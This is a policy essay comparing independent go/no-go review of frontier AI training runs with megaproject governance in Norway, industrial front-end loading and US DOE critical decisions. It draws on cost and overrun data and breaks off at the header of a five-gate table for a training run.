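# Independent go/no-go review for frontier AI training runs: what megaproject governance teaches

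## Training runs as large projects

A go/no-go review examines a large project and ends in a decision on whether it may enter its next phase. The decision can be go, go with conditions, delay or stop. Governments and energy companies hold such reviews for railways, dams and oil fields. An AI company faces the same decision when it is about to commit a very large amount of computing to a new model whose abilities it cannot fully predict.

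The go/no-go decision happens at a gate, a fixed point past which a project may not continue without approval. The sponsor is the organisation that wants the project and gains if it proceeds, which for a training run is the AI company. An independent reviewer is a person or body that examines the project and has no stake in whether it goes ahead.

A frontier training run is the computation that produces one of the most capable AI models of its time. A megaproject is a project that costs about a billion dollars or more, usually with many parties and years of work. Megaprojects are worth studying here because researchers have followed hundreds of large projects from the first estimate to the final bill, and some governments have tried outside review on many of them. Norway, for example, sends its largest state projects to external reviewers before parliament funds them. Most of that record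 concerns money. There is a fair amount of evidence that review reduces cost overruns but much less that it prevents harm, which is what people mainly worry about with frontier AI.

### From computing contract to release

Companies must commit money to a training run long before it starts, because it needs data centres full of specialised chips. *The finances of AI* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion, plus $0.9 billion a year to operate it. Companies that rent data centre capacity also have to sign contracts early. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has promised its suppliers at least $475 billion for future cloud computing. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company owes much of that even if customers make little use of its models.

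That money is sunk for the company as a whole, so stopping later will not recover it, but it is not tied to any one run. If a reviewer halts a run, the company can use the same chips to serve customers or train something else, but it loses time and its preferred use of the chips.

Before committing to a full-sized run, researchers train models at various scales to see which ideas work. They also generate synthetic data, which is training material produced by other models, and train some models that they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared the cost of final runs with total spending on research computing. For two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, they took the total from stock-market filings and priced the training of the released models separately. For OpenAI, they used an earlier estimate for 2024. Final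 runs made up 9.6 percent of research computing spending at OpenAI, 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax. A company has therefore probably already spent most of its research computing budget before the full-sized run starts, though what the researchers learned stays useful whatever happens to the run.

Then the company starts pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text by training on an enormous amount of it. Engineers follow progress through the pretraining loss, which Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes as a measure of how well the raw model compresses the information in text. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, adds that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be when pretraining ends. The company spends the money for this phase day by day, so stopping halfway saves roughly half of it. Developers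 save copies of the model as they go, and a halted run can usually resume from the last copy. The main loss from a pause is therefore weeks of time, plus any income forgone while the chips are idle.

Later training is mostly reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever scores well. Kaplan says the model learns in this phase to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful and harmless assistant. According to Epoch AI, pretraining took 90 to 99 percent of training compute when legislators drafted the EU's AI Act, but later stages can now use a significant amount. These stages can also change the model substantially without changing its loss. Three successive Claude models (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet) had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of ability, according to Radar Digital's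 *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. The testers did not use the same set-up for every model, so a three-point gap may mean little, but a twelve-point gap is harder to explain that way. By the time later training begins, the developer has already spent the full cost of pretraining and cannot recover it.

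Once a model is finished, its training cost is sunk, and the company can benefit from using it internally before any customer sees it. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic published measurements of three unreleased internal models, from August, September and November. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that the November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had on sale. Internal use matters because AI systems now do part of the work of building their successors, a trend Anthropic set out to track in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

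The last stage is release, when the remaining expense is the computing that serves customers. The company can stop paying for that by withdrawing the model, but withdrawal works only while the company hosts the model itself. If it publishes the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone may keep a copy.

### What a run costs and how long it takes

AI companies seldom publish the cost of a run, so outsiders estimate it from the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that the training needed. Denain and Wu use this conversion:

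cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second of one chip × utilisation × 3,600) × price of one chip for one hour

A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 112 million chip-hours and cost about $225 million at $2 per chip-hour. This assumes 25 percent utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves in practice, on the chip that Denain and Wu assume, which peaks at 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second. Across their full range of assumptions for pretraining (15 to 35 percent utilisation and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour), the cost ranges from $120 million to $560 million. Newer chips would lower the cost, while reinforcement learning would raise it because it uses the chips less efficiently.

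The example is close to current practice. Radar Digital reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new records, took less than 10^26 FLOP. That figure includes later training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov points out that the biggest models could still have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of them. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's data to chart the cost of the most expensive run to date across the industry. By July 2026 that cost was in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times that of GPT-4 in 2023. An older Epoch AI study had projected runs above a billion dollars by 2027. It also found that computing hardware made up 47 to 67 percent of the cost of developing a model, research staff 29 to 49 percent, and energy only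 2 to 6 percent.

A single run, then, is usually a bit too small to count as a megaproject, but the programme behind it is large enough. If the $225 million run took the same share of research computing as the final runs in Denain and Wu's three companies, the programme's total cost would be between $1 billion and $2.3 billion. This estimate is rough because their shares cover a year's spending on several models, not the history of one.

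The sponsor's other spending is far larger than the cost of a single run. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and less than a third on serving customers. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts its computing and infrastructure spending at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter alone. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion for the year, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. A $225 million run is a little over 2 percent of Anthropic's bill for that quarter, so abandoning one would not bankrupt the company. The financial pressure to go ahead comes from the company's larger spending commitments, which it can probably pay for only by steadily producing better models.

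Epoch AI found that the time frontier language models spend in training has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It estimates that a company planning a run longer than 8.6 months would do better to start later, with improved algorithms and chips. It expects the trend to reach that length around May 2027, with a 90 percent interval from August 2025 to September 2029. The same trend implies that the largest runs of late 2026 will last roughly seven months.

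### How far megaprojects miss their estimates

Cost overrun is the actual cost minus the estimated cost, as a percentage of the estimate. Some researchers use the estimate made at the decision to build, while others use the price at contract award, which comes later and is often higher. Studies can therefore report very different overruns for the same project.

Planners can account for uncertainty by replacing a single cost estimate with a range of cost levels. P50 is the level that a project has an estimated 50 percent chance of staying within, and P85 is the level with an estimated 85 percent chance. Suppose a sponsor expects to spend $200 million, and 20 similar projects have already finished. Ten of them cost at most 20 percent more than estimated, and 17 cost at most 60 percent more. P50 for the new project is then $240 million and P85 is $320 million. If the project ends up costing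 $300 million, it is 50 percent over the sponsor's estimate and 25 percent over P50, but still under P85.

*Survival of the Un-fittest* (Flyvbjerg, 2013) covers 258 transport projects in 20 countries, with costs measured in constant prices from the decision to build. Nine out of ten cost more than estimated, and estimates did not improve over the 70 years of data. The promoters of the Channel Tunnel told investors that 10 percent would be a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs, but construction costs overran by 80 percent.

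Average cost overruns vary widely across other types of project. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) cites averages for 25 types, ranging from 1 percent to 238 percent, from Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner's 2023 book *How Big Things Get Done*. The paper also collects figures from separate studies of particular types. The nuclear figure below comes from *How Big Things Get Done*, as reported in energyskeptic's blog post *Why large projects fail. Especially Renewable Energy*.

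| Project type | Mean cost overrun | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Olympic Games | 157% | Cantarelli and colleagues |
| Nuclear power plants | 120% | energyskeptic |
| Dams | 96% | Cantarelli and colleagues |
| Information technology | 73% | Cantarelli and colleagues |
| Rail | 40–45% | Cantarelli and colleagues; Flyvbjerg |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34% | Flyvbjerg |
| Roads | 20% | Flyvbjerg |

Average overruns understate the risk of large projects because a minority overrun by far more than the rest. *Why do large projects go over budget?*, published by strategy+business, reports a mean overrun of 62 percent across the projects in Flyvbjerg and Gardner's book, and 91.5 percent of those projects went over budget, over schedule or both. NASA's James Webb Space Telescope overran by 450 percent.

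Two behavioural explanations dominate the literature. Optimism bias is the sincere tendency to expect lower costs, shorter schedules and smaller risks than experience supports. Strategic misrepresentation is the deliberate understating of costs or risks to win approval. Other researchers blame complexity and honest error, and the debate is unresolved. The two behavioural causes can produce the same misleading estimate, but they call for different remedies. Flyvbjerg thinks that simple reality checks can temper optimism, but that misrepresentation benefits the people who do it, so restraining it requires holding them to account.

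### What training runs share with megaprojects

Training runs most clearly resemble other large projects in their large early commitments. In Flyvbjerg's account of major infrastructure, planners often lock in one concept early and hardly examine the alternatives. AI companies lock in computing capacity rather than a design. They have more freedom than a railway company that has bought its route, because they can still choose what to train, but they have little freedom not to train at all.

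Sponsors also have a stake in the go/no-go decision. A railway promoter competes with other promoters for funds and approval. An AI company competes for customers and may have creditors to repay. Kahn reports that Anthropic told prospective shareholders it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its computing commitments. Anthropic also assesses its own models. Promoters of other projects have misrepresented risks under these conditions, though this doesn't show that anyone at an AI company has done so.

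Forecasts of megaprojects' costs and benefits are poor. Nobody outside the AI companies can say whether training runs also go over budget, because the companies rarely disclose how they divide up their computing, but forecasts of what a model will be able to do are visibly weak. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates that since the start of 2026 OpenAI's pretraining loss has been falling four to ten times faster than it did from 2022 to 2025. Radar Digital reports that measures of ability have not sped up to match, and that researchers do not agree on why. A forecast based on loss alone would therefore have predicted larger gains in ability than those measured.

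### Where the comparison breaks down

Megaprojects take years, often including a long planning period before construction starts, while a training run takes months. Anthropic's three internal models appeared in August, September and November 2026.

Comparable cases are also scarce. Flyvbjerg had 258 transport projects spanning seven decades. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model to use more than 10^26 FLOP, and it projects only about 30 such models by the start of 2027. Those 30 are also not much alike, because the balance between pretraining and later training has shifted so much over that period.

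Training runs also differ from megaprojects in who bears the harm from a mistake. When a tunnel goes over budget, the loss falls mainly on its investors or the taxpayers behind it. Much of the possible harm from a frontier model would fall on people who neither paid for the training run nor had any say in it. The difference is one of degree, because some megaprojects, especially dams and nuclear plants, also endanger other people, but overrun figures do not measure that danger.

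The last difference works in the reviewer's favour. A company can test a trained model before releasing it, and can test saved copies during training, but nobody can run trains through a half-built tunnel to find out whether the finished one will be profitable. Tests find only what the testers think to look for, and a model used inside the company can do damage before release. Still, a company can keep a finished model off the market and continue using it, as Anthropic was doing with three models in December 2026, whereas a finished railway that carries no passengers is close to a total loss.

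## Norway's record on external review and cost overruns

Norway has required outside review of its largest state projects since 2000. *The Impact of External Quality Assurance of Costs Estimates on Cost Overruns* (Odeck, Welde and Volden, 2015) traces the rule to a series of scandals in the 1980s and 1990s. A government working group looked at 11 projects and found that eight had overrun. At first the reviewers examined only costs and management plans, shortly before parliament voted on the money. In 2005 the government added a much earlier review of the basic concept. The early review is called QA1 and the late one QA2 (QA stands for quality assurance). The two reviews are the gates in Norway's State Project Model.

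### How the State Project Model works

The model covers state projects expected to cost more than 1 billion kroner (roughly $100 million), or 300 million kroner for digital projects, according to *A description of the quality assurance scheme* from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU). NTNU's Concept research programme follows the projects. Oil and gas investments are exempt, as are state-owned companies that make their own investment decisions. Many of the covered projects are too small to count as megaprojects. The reviewed roads that Odeck and his co-authors studied had an average estimated cost of about €160 million, which is closer to the price of a single training run.

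The responsible ministry or its agency begins a project by writing a conceptual appraisal. *Statlige KS-prosjekter som har stoppet opp* (Jordal, Samset and Whist, 2018) gives the example of an island region that wants a better link to the mainland. The ministry would have to compare three options in equal detail: a bridge, an undersea tunnel, and the "zero alternative" of keeping the ferry. In QA1, outside consultants check the appraisal, do their own cost-benefit and uncertainty analyses, and rank the options. The Cabinet then decides whether to take any of them further.

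In the pre-project phase that follows, the agency prepares a full cost estimate, a management plan and at least two possible contract strategies. The QA2 consultants examine these, make their own estimate of the cost and its uncertainty, and recommend a budget. If the documents are inadequate, the review stops until the ministry supplies better ones. According to NTNU, QA2 normally takes two to five months. An official survey, *Kartlegging av tid og kostnader ved KS-ordningen* (2016), found that QA2 took 163 days on average and QA1 took 246, so QA1 alone would take longer than a seven-month training run.

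Parliament then votes on the project and sets its budget, usually slightly below P85. The small deduction is for features that the agency could drop if money ran short. The agency itself works to a lower target, near P50, and needs its ministry's consent to exceed it. For the $200 million project in the earlier example, with a P50 of $240 million and a P85 of $320 million, Parliament would approve a little under $320 million, but the agency would plan to spend $240 million. The difference is a contingency reserve, and keeping it out of the agency's target gives the agency less incentive to spend it.

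The ministry responsible for the project buys the review in cooperation with the Ministry of Finance. It must hire one of seven consortia of consultants that hold framework agreements with the Ministry of Finance, and consultants who have already worked on a project may not review it.

The consultants only advise. They have no role in the political process that follows, and parliament can reject the project or set a budget above or below the one they recommend. *The Norwegian front-end governance regime of major public projects* (Christensen, 2011) drew on interviews, public documents and two cases, and concluded that the consultants play a mainly supportive role and that political leaders can use the reviews to increase their control.

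### Costs before and after the scheme

Odeck and colleagues tested the effect of QA2 on roads, the sector with the most projects. They compared final costs with approved budgets, all in 2012 prices, for completed projects with estimates above 500 million kroner, the threshold at the time. Eighteen projects had estimates from before 2000 and 22 from 2000 or later.

| Final cost against budget | Before the scheme (18 roads) | Under the scheme (22 roads) |
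|---|---|---|
| Mean deviation | +13.1% | −10.8% |
| Median deviation | +6.5% | −10.8% |
| Largest overrun | 70.5% | 19.6% |
| Largest underrun | 22.7% | 47.0% |
| Share over budget | 72% | 27% |
| Share under budget | 22% | 68% |

Overruns fell from 13 of 18 road projects to 6 of 22. Even with so few projects, a change this large is very unlikely to be due to chance (the test of the difference in means gives p = 0.0005).

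Later counts also cover other kinds of state project. *Avoiding Cost Overrun Through Stochastic Cost Estimation and External Quality Assurance* (Welde and Klakegg, 2022) found that about a quarter of 96 projects went over budget. On average, those projects cost 4.4 percent more than P50 and 4.8 percent less than the budget, according to *State of Norwegian Projects* (Klakegg, 2025). *Cost and schedule performance in large government projects* (Welde and Engebø, 2024) extended the count to 111 projects. *Nytt fra Concept-programmet* (Volden, 2025) reports that 27 percent of these exceeded the budget and 58 percent exceeded the agency's target.

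These results are good compared with the 258 transport projects in Flyvbjerg's data, nine out of ten of which overran, but not quite as good as P85 budgets should produce. If budgets sat exactly at P85, about 15 percent of the 111 projects, or 17, would exceed them, but about 30 did. Setting budgets slightly below P85 explains part of the gap, but probably not all of it. Results have also worsened slightly, since 80 percent of the first 40 projects to reach operation stayed within budget, against 73 percent of the 111. Volden, who leads the Concept programme, calls the cost control reasonably good but the trend negative. Schedules are worse, with about half of the projects finishing late. The average delay across all projects was ten months, although the median was only two.

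### Fewer overruns without much better forecasts

A sponsor can reduce overruns by asking for more money, without forecasting any better. Odeck and colleagues found signs of this in Norway, where road projects cost on average 13 percent more than estimated before the external review scheme and 11 percent less after it. They concluded that the roads agency had started to systematically overestimate its costs.

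Their comparison is a crude one, because overruns and underruns within each period cancel out in the average. The root-mean-square error avoids this by squaring each project's miss, so that the signs disappear. It follows from figures they report:

root-mean-square error = √(mean² + standard deviation²)

By this measure the typical error fell from about 25 percent to about 20 percent. But without one road in the earlier group, which overran by 70.5 percent, the earlier figure would also be about 20 percent. The scheme may have prevented a few extreme overruns, which would be worth a lot, but 40 roads are too few to tell.

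Underruns are also a problem, because money that parliament reserves for one road is not available for another. Odeck and colleagues point out that users then wait longer for projects the state could have afforded. A padded budget is still a less serious error than an underestimate that gets a bad project approved.

Final costs averaged 3 percent below the consultants' own estimates and 11 percent below the agency's. Odeck and colleagues had expected the agency's estimates to be closer, since it had far more experience of building roads. The difference is significant only at the 10 percent level, and a small average error can hide large overestimates and underestimates. Still, the result is some evidence that outsiders with less specialised knowledge can produce less biased estimates.

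Jørgensen, Welde and Halkjelsvik (2021), in *Evaluation of Probabilistic Project Cost Estimates*, examined whether the forecasts for 69 large state projects distinguished risky projects from safe ones. The P50 estimates were quite accurate, and the ranges around them were reasonably well calibrated, meaning final costs fell inside the ranges about as often as they should have. But the width of a range gave no useful information about which projects were more uncertain. For example, if three out of 20 projects are going to exceed their budgets, a forecaster who gives every project a 15 percent chance of doing so will be perfectly calibrated without knowing which three they are.

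A finance ministry with hundreds of projects can tolerate this weakness, because savings on some projects can pay for overruns on others. It would be a serious weakness in a reviewer deciding whether to halt one particular training run. Greater caution doesn't fix it. *External quality assurance of defence investment projects*, a study by the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI) of reviews from 2019 to 2025, found that external reviewers consistently rated uncertainty higher than the project teams did. The reviewers may well have been right on average, but a reviewer who adds the same margin to every project is no better at identifying the dangerous one.

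### How much of the improvement came from the reviews

The road study compares two periods, so anything else that changed around 2000 could explain part of the result. Odeck and colleagues tried to rule this out by looking at projects of other sizes. Average overruns went from 10.9 percent before 2000 to 11.4 percent afterwards for roads below 50 million kroner, and from 6.6 to 7.4 percent for roads of 50 to 100 million kroner. Neither change is statistically significant. A general improvement in Norwegian road building would probably have shown up in these groups too.

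For roads above 100 million kroner, however, the average moved from a 9.4 percent overrun to a 3.8 percent underrun, and many of those roads were still too small for compulsory review. Subtracting the 40 roads in the main comparison leaves 29 unreviewed large roads in each period. Their average overrun would have fallen from about 7 percent to between 1 and 2 percent, an improvement of five or six percentage points, against 24 points for the roads in the main comparison. This estimate is rough because the two sets of figures don't match perfectly, but it suggests that something besides review was improving large projects.

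Odeck and colleagues think the scheme also affected projects outside it, because the agency estimates all its large projects in the same way. Other reforms are also plausible explanations. Klakegg says that in the mid-1990s, several years before the scheme, the roads agency began using stochastic estimation, which treats the cost as a range of probabilities. In *Do cost overruns of road projects improve after reorganization?*, Odeck studied 1,045 road projects and found that the average overrun was down to 4 percent by 2004–2007. He suggested that a reorganisation of the same agency might be responsible, especially for the larger projects.

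The baseline may have changed as well. Budgets under the scheme include a contingency reserve. Odeck and colleagues treat the earlier budgets as P85 figures too, but their data start in 1993, before stochastic estimation was standard practice, so some early budgets probably lacked a comparable reserve. If so, part of the 24-point swing comes from adding the reserve. The comparison with P50 in Welde and Klakegg's data avoids this problem, but it includes no projects from before the scheme.

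Sweden is a useful comparison because it has no equivalent of QA2. Welde, Aass and Haaskjold, in *Kostnadskontroll i prosjekters tidligfase*, cite a Swedish study in which transport projects cost only 1 percent more than the estimate at the formal investment decision. This suggests that a country can control costs well during construction without external reviewers. However, *Governance regimes for large transport infrastructure investment projects*, which compares Norway and Sweden using documents and ten interviews, cites other Swedish researchers who report that overruns persist and that reliable figures for final costs are hard to find. It concludes that governance systems like these can avoid overruns by increasing budgets.

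The prospect of review also appears to have changed how agencies behave. An early study cited in the same comparison found that the gap between the agencies' estimates and the consultants' narrowed systematically after the scheme began. The agencies may have become more careful because they knew someone would check. The consultants' estimates could also have moved towards the agencies', but in the road data the agency's figures ended up higher than the consultants', which suggests that changes in the agencies' estimates explain at least part of the narrowing.

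Most of this research comes from people who work for Concept or receive its funding, and the Ministry of Finance, which runs the scheme, pays for Concept. Their work is still worth taking seriously, because they have published plenty of unflattering results, but few of the evaluations are as independent as the scheme requires its own reviewers to be. External review probably reduced overruns on large Norwegian projects, partly through larger budgets, but nobody has isolated the size of its effect.

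### Cost growth before the final gate

The figures so far measure costs from parliament's decision onwards, so they miss earlier increases in the estimate. Welde and Odeck (2017), in *Cost escalations in the front-end of projects*, found substantial increases before the formal decision to build, even for Norwegian roads with small overruns afterwards. They worried that false early figures could lead the government to choose the wrong concept.

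QA1 was supposed to help with this, but at first it didn't help enough. Welde and colleagues summarise a study of 27 projects that had been through both reviews, in which the estimate grew by an average of 43 percent between QA1 and QA2, after inflation. Suppose that the Cabinet approves a concept at 1,000 million kroner. With average growth the estimate reaches 1,430 million by QA2. If the project then exceeds P50 by 4.4 percent, it ends up costing about 1,490 million. The official record shows a miss of 4 percent, but the final cost is 49 percent above the figure the Cabinet relied on. (The two averages come from different groups of projects, so this is only an illustration.)

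In 2017 the government tightened the rules for the period between the reviews. Each project now has a formal cost target, and the agency must log every change to the project's content or cost. *The Norwegian state project model* (Hanssen, 2025), written by a Ministry of Finance official, adds that large changes to the concept or the target must go back to the Cabinet.

Growth in cost estimates does seem to have slowed. Among 12 later projects, the estimate fell by an average of 3 percent between QA1 and QA2, although several had also shrunk in scope. In 20 projects under the new rules, Welde and colleagues found that estimates at the end of the pre-project phase averaged 3 percent above the target. But the agency sets the target some time after the Cabinet has chosen a concept, so that figure excludes any growth in between.

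The change logs give some idea of why estimates grow. Three-quarters of the recorded changes raised the cost and 18 percent lowered it. Costs rose mainly because the agency had worked out the project in more detail, while new demands from outside accounted for very little. Most reductions came from deliberate decisions to cut or redesign something. The logs often omit who made a decision, when, or what it cost. Some of the 12 people Welde and colleagues interviewed thought the new rules had made decisions slower and more complicated, but they were positive about the rules overall.

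### Projects that stopped or changed

A gate should stop bad projects as well as prevent overruns on approved ones. Jordal and colleagues followed 104 proposals that had been through QA1 by September 2018. They expected about 80 percent to go ahead, many in an improved form. Sponsors had withdrawn the other 20 percent or so, or the government had rejected them or put them on hold, most often because of doubts about the need for the project or its benefits. The backers of a bid to hold the Olympics in Tromsø withdrew after QA1, when the project looked much more expensive and uncertain than they had assumed.

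Hanssen gives a much higher figure. Of 128 proposals at QA1, 71 had been rejected or were on hold, and the other 57 had moved into the pre-project phase. The two counts probably differ because Jordal and colleagues included projects still in planning among those they expected to go ahead, whereas Hanssen has no separate category for undecided cases. At QA2 the share was far lower, at 29 of 237 projects. Some of that difference is to be expected, since weak proposals may already have dropped out, but most projects at QA2 had never been through QA1.

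Neither count shows how many projects stopped because of the reviewers. Jordal and colleagues describe their report as a survey of what happened, not an evaluation, and they found that political bargaining and lack of funds also delayed projects. They credit the scheme with considerably improving proposals, but they had no comparison group to show what ministries would have done without it.

The comparison with Sweden is more sceptical about the choice of projects. It cites research in which neither costs nor benefits seemed to influence which roads Norway selected. Some projects also come to review as part of a transport package that national and local politicians have already negotiated, so reviewers of a single road have to contend with the whole agreement. The comparison concludes that such systems are unlikely to stop projects with poor returns "if these are wanted by political majorities".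 An AI company's board that badly wants a new model could be just as hard to dissuade.

### Benefits and harm

Concept also evaluates projects after they have been in use for some years, and it had completed 45 such evaluations by late 2025. The evaluators judge how efficiently the agency delivered each project, whether it met its goals, what other effects it had, how relevant and durable it is, and how its value to society compares with its cost. Volden reports that most projects met a real need but the state could have achieved the same goals more cheaply. She also thinks side effects, good and bad, deserve more attention.

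Side effects are the closest this research comes to measuring harm. None of the studies compares deaths, injuries or environmental damage in projects with and without external review, so the Norwegian record offers no direct evidence on whether review makes projects safer. Norway's success with costs may not carry over to safety, because it came partly from budget reserves, which can cover unexpected costs but can't undo injuries.

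Serious harm would also be much harder to study than cost overruns, because disasters are rare. Every project has a final cost, so data from even 40 roads can be enough to detect a change. But if none of the 22 reviewed roads had caused a serious accident, the true rate could still be as high as 13 percent per project, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. With no serious accidents in 111 projects, the upper limit would be 2.7 percent, or about one in 37.

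## Where to place the decision points

Far more Norwegian projects stopped or stalled at the early review than at the late one. By the late review, ministries had usually settled on a concept. Energy and industrial projects usually have several successive gates, and each approval covers only the next phase. A training run could have gates in similar places, though a reviewer would know different things at each one.

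### Front-end loading in industry

Front-end loading (FEL) is the work of defining an industrial project before the company commits most of the money. It usually has three phases with a gate at the end of each. In FEL 1 a business unit looks for an opportunity worth pursuing. In FEL 2 a project team compares designs and settles the scope. In FEL 3 engineers develop the chosen design until they can fix a budget and a schedule. The gate after FEL 3 is the final investment decision, when the company commits to building.

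Much of the evidence on these gates comes from Independent Project Analysis (IPA), a consultancy that Edward Merrow founded to compare companies' projects with a database of past ones. Barshop (2014), in *Defending the FEL 1 Gate*, names three main documents for the first gate: a project charter, a cost estimate and an economic model. They don't have to be precise, and at some companies the cost estimate is still uncertain by 50 percent in either direction. The gatekeepers only have to judge whether the likely benefit justifies further work and whether the money would be better spent on other projects.

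Barshop, then IPA's chief operating officer, considers this first gate the hardest to enforce. The business unit that wants the project normally runs the phase and employs the people who write the business case. When IPA asked its clients how often their FEL 1 projects had explored the alternatives thoroughly and had a robust economic analysis, the most common answer was "sometimes". IPA also scored companies on how many kinds of checks they made on the three documents, and only those with high scores had consistently good FEL 1 work.

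Merrow, in *Oil and Gas Industry Megaprojects*, judges projects by how closely their results matched what was promised at the final investment decision. Only 22 percent of oil and gas megaprojects succeeded, against about half in other process industries. The failures cost 33 percent more than promised after adjusting for inflation and took 30 percent longer to build, and 64 percent of them had serious production problems in their first two years. Merrow blames poor cooperation between the companies' specialist departments, which made the projects more sensitive to weak preparation and rushed schedules. All of these projects had passed an investment gate, so having a gate guarantees very little.

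Gates may also be getting weaker. Mishra (2025), in *4 Big Challenges for Project and Engineering Leaders to Solve*, reports that companies often choose an end date for a strategic project and plan backwards from it. Construction then has to start on time however poorly the team has defined the project. An AI company that announces a launch date before it starts training would be doing the same.

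In the same issue of IPA's newsletter, Barshop measured the harm this kind of hurry can do. He compared twelve low-carbon projects, many of them seeking subsidies with deadlines, with 436 projects of similar technical complexity from the same period. The low-carbon projects had reached their investment decisions with "Poor" definition on IPA's scale and with schedules 14 percent shorter than average, while the comparison projects had "Fair" definition on average. The figures exclude the pandemic's effects on prices and schedules.

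| | 12 rushed projects | 436 other projects |
|---|---|---|
| Definition at the investment decision | Poor | Fair |
| Average cost growth | 31% | 0% |
| Average schedule slip | 46% | 25% |

Barshop gives the example of a project that would normally take 30 months. The rushed version is planned for 26 months and takes about 38. But an ordinary project with a 30-month plan and the average slip would also take about 38 months, so the rushed team would have skimped on preparation without finishing any earlier. If 30 months is instead the actual duration of ordinary projects, the rushed one finishes eight months later. Twelve projects is a small sample, and subsidised projects may differ in other ways. IPA also sells assessments of front-end work, so it has an interest in showing that such work is worthwhile.

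### The Department of Energy's critical decisions

The US Department of Energy (DOE) has five gates, which it calls critical decisions, for projects such as nuclear weapons plants and waste-treatment facilities. Under DOE's *Program and Project Management for the Acquisition of Capital Assets* (2026), each critical decision is a permission to commit more resources. This order, numbered 413.3C, replaced Order 413.3B in August 2026.

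| Gate | Decision | What must exist first |
|---|---|---|
| CD-0 | Is there a need? | A statement of need that names no particular solution; a rough cost range |
| CD-1 | Which solution? | A comparison of alternatives, independent of the construction contractor; a conceptual design; a preliminary cost range |
| CD-2 | What scope, cost and completion date? | A design at least 90 percent complete for most nuclear facilities; an independent review of the proposed baseline |
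| CD-3 | Start building? | A final design; a review of readiness to build |
| CD-4 | Start operating? | Proof that the project meets its completion criteria; a readiness review and a full safety analysis for most nuclear facilities |

New technology has to mature along with the design. On the largest projects and on first-of-a-kind ones, each critical technology should work in a laboratory by CD-1 and as a prototype in realistic conditions by CD-2.

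The order also requires decisions between gates. If the top of the cost range grows by more than half after CD-1, the project team must reconsider its choice of solution. If a project will miss its CD-2 baseline, the official who approved it must terminate the project or set a new baseline.

Two features of the order are especially relevant to training runs. First, safety work on nuclear facilities starts early. Officials record safety expectations at CD-0, and the project team prepares a hazard analysis by CD-1 and a fuller safety analysis by CD-2. Second, DOE lets project managers buy equipment with long delivery times before CD-2, the only case in which a decision may come out of sequence. AI companies do something similar, on a much larger scale, when they sign computing contracts long before they know what they will train.

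### How the gates perform

In *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 16 weapons-infrastructure projects that had passed the baseline gate. By June 2025 they were $4.8 billion, or 34 percent, over their combined approved budgets of $14.2 billion. Nine had exceeded, or were expected to exceed, their original budgets by more than 20 percent. Six were officially still on target, but three of those were having their baselines revised and the other three were too new to judge.

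Two buildings of one project, the Uranium Processing Facility in Tennessee, account for almost 80 percent of the excess. GAO attributes the overruns mostly to poor management by contractors, poor work by suppliers and rising prices. Weak project definition early on also contributes. The estimate for a lithium plant that has not yet reached the baseline gate has risen from at most $1.5 billion to possibly more than $6 billion, and officials partly blame an inadequate conceptual design.

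The first gate is weak at DOE as well. GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026) found that 11 of 21 statements of need already named a solution, such as "a new mercury treatment facility". DOE officials saw no problem because later stages examine alternatives, but GAO found cases where officials had not pursued cheaper options because they already had a preferred one. An AI company would be doing the same if it stated a need for a larger model rather than for a system that can do a particular job.

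DOE's gates do not seem to stop many projects. Of the 28 projects in the weapons report, two had been put on hold because of funding, and one of those has restarted. In all four recent cases where DOE ruled on a project that had outgrown its baseline, it approved a new baseline. GAO reports that the Uranium Processing Facility continued at $10.35 billion, nearly $4 billion more than before. But GAO lists only active projects, so any that DOE had already cancelled would be missing.

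Barshop argues that teams learn to do the work properly when they expect someone to check it, so a good gate should only occasionally have to stop a project. But a committee that approves everything would also have a low stop rate, so a better test is what happens to a project that falls short of the requirements. At a plutonium plant at Savannah River in South Carolina, officials changed the rules so that the project could set its baseline with the design 60 percent complete instead of 90, and start construction even earlier. The plant's estimated cost, once $6.9 billion to $11.1 billion, may now exceed $22 billion. The exemption did not necessarily cause the increase, but projects with costs this uncertain are the ones that most need a finished design.

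DOE has also been relaxing its reviews more generally. GAO's *Department of Energy* (2026) describes a 2025 instruction to delegate more approvals and hold fewer independent reviews, which could affect 66 of 80 current projects. Laboratory directors, who work for the contractors, can now approve critical decisions for 20 projects. DOE's project management office, which conducts independent assessments, lost about 60 percent of its staff in 2025, according to GAO. It is too early to see the effect on results.

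### Five gates on a training run

The table below applies the same approach to the $225 million, seven-month run from the earlier example. "First internal use" means the first time the model can act through tools such as a web browser or a command line, even in a test.

| Gate | What a reviewer can know | What a stop costs | Harm still preventable |
|---|---|---|---|
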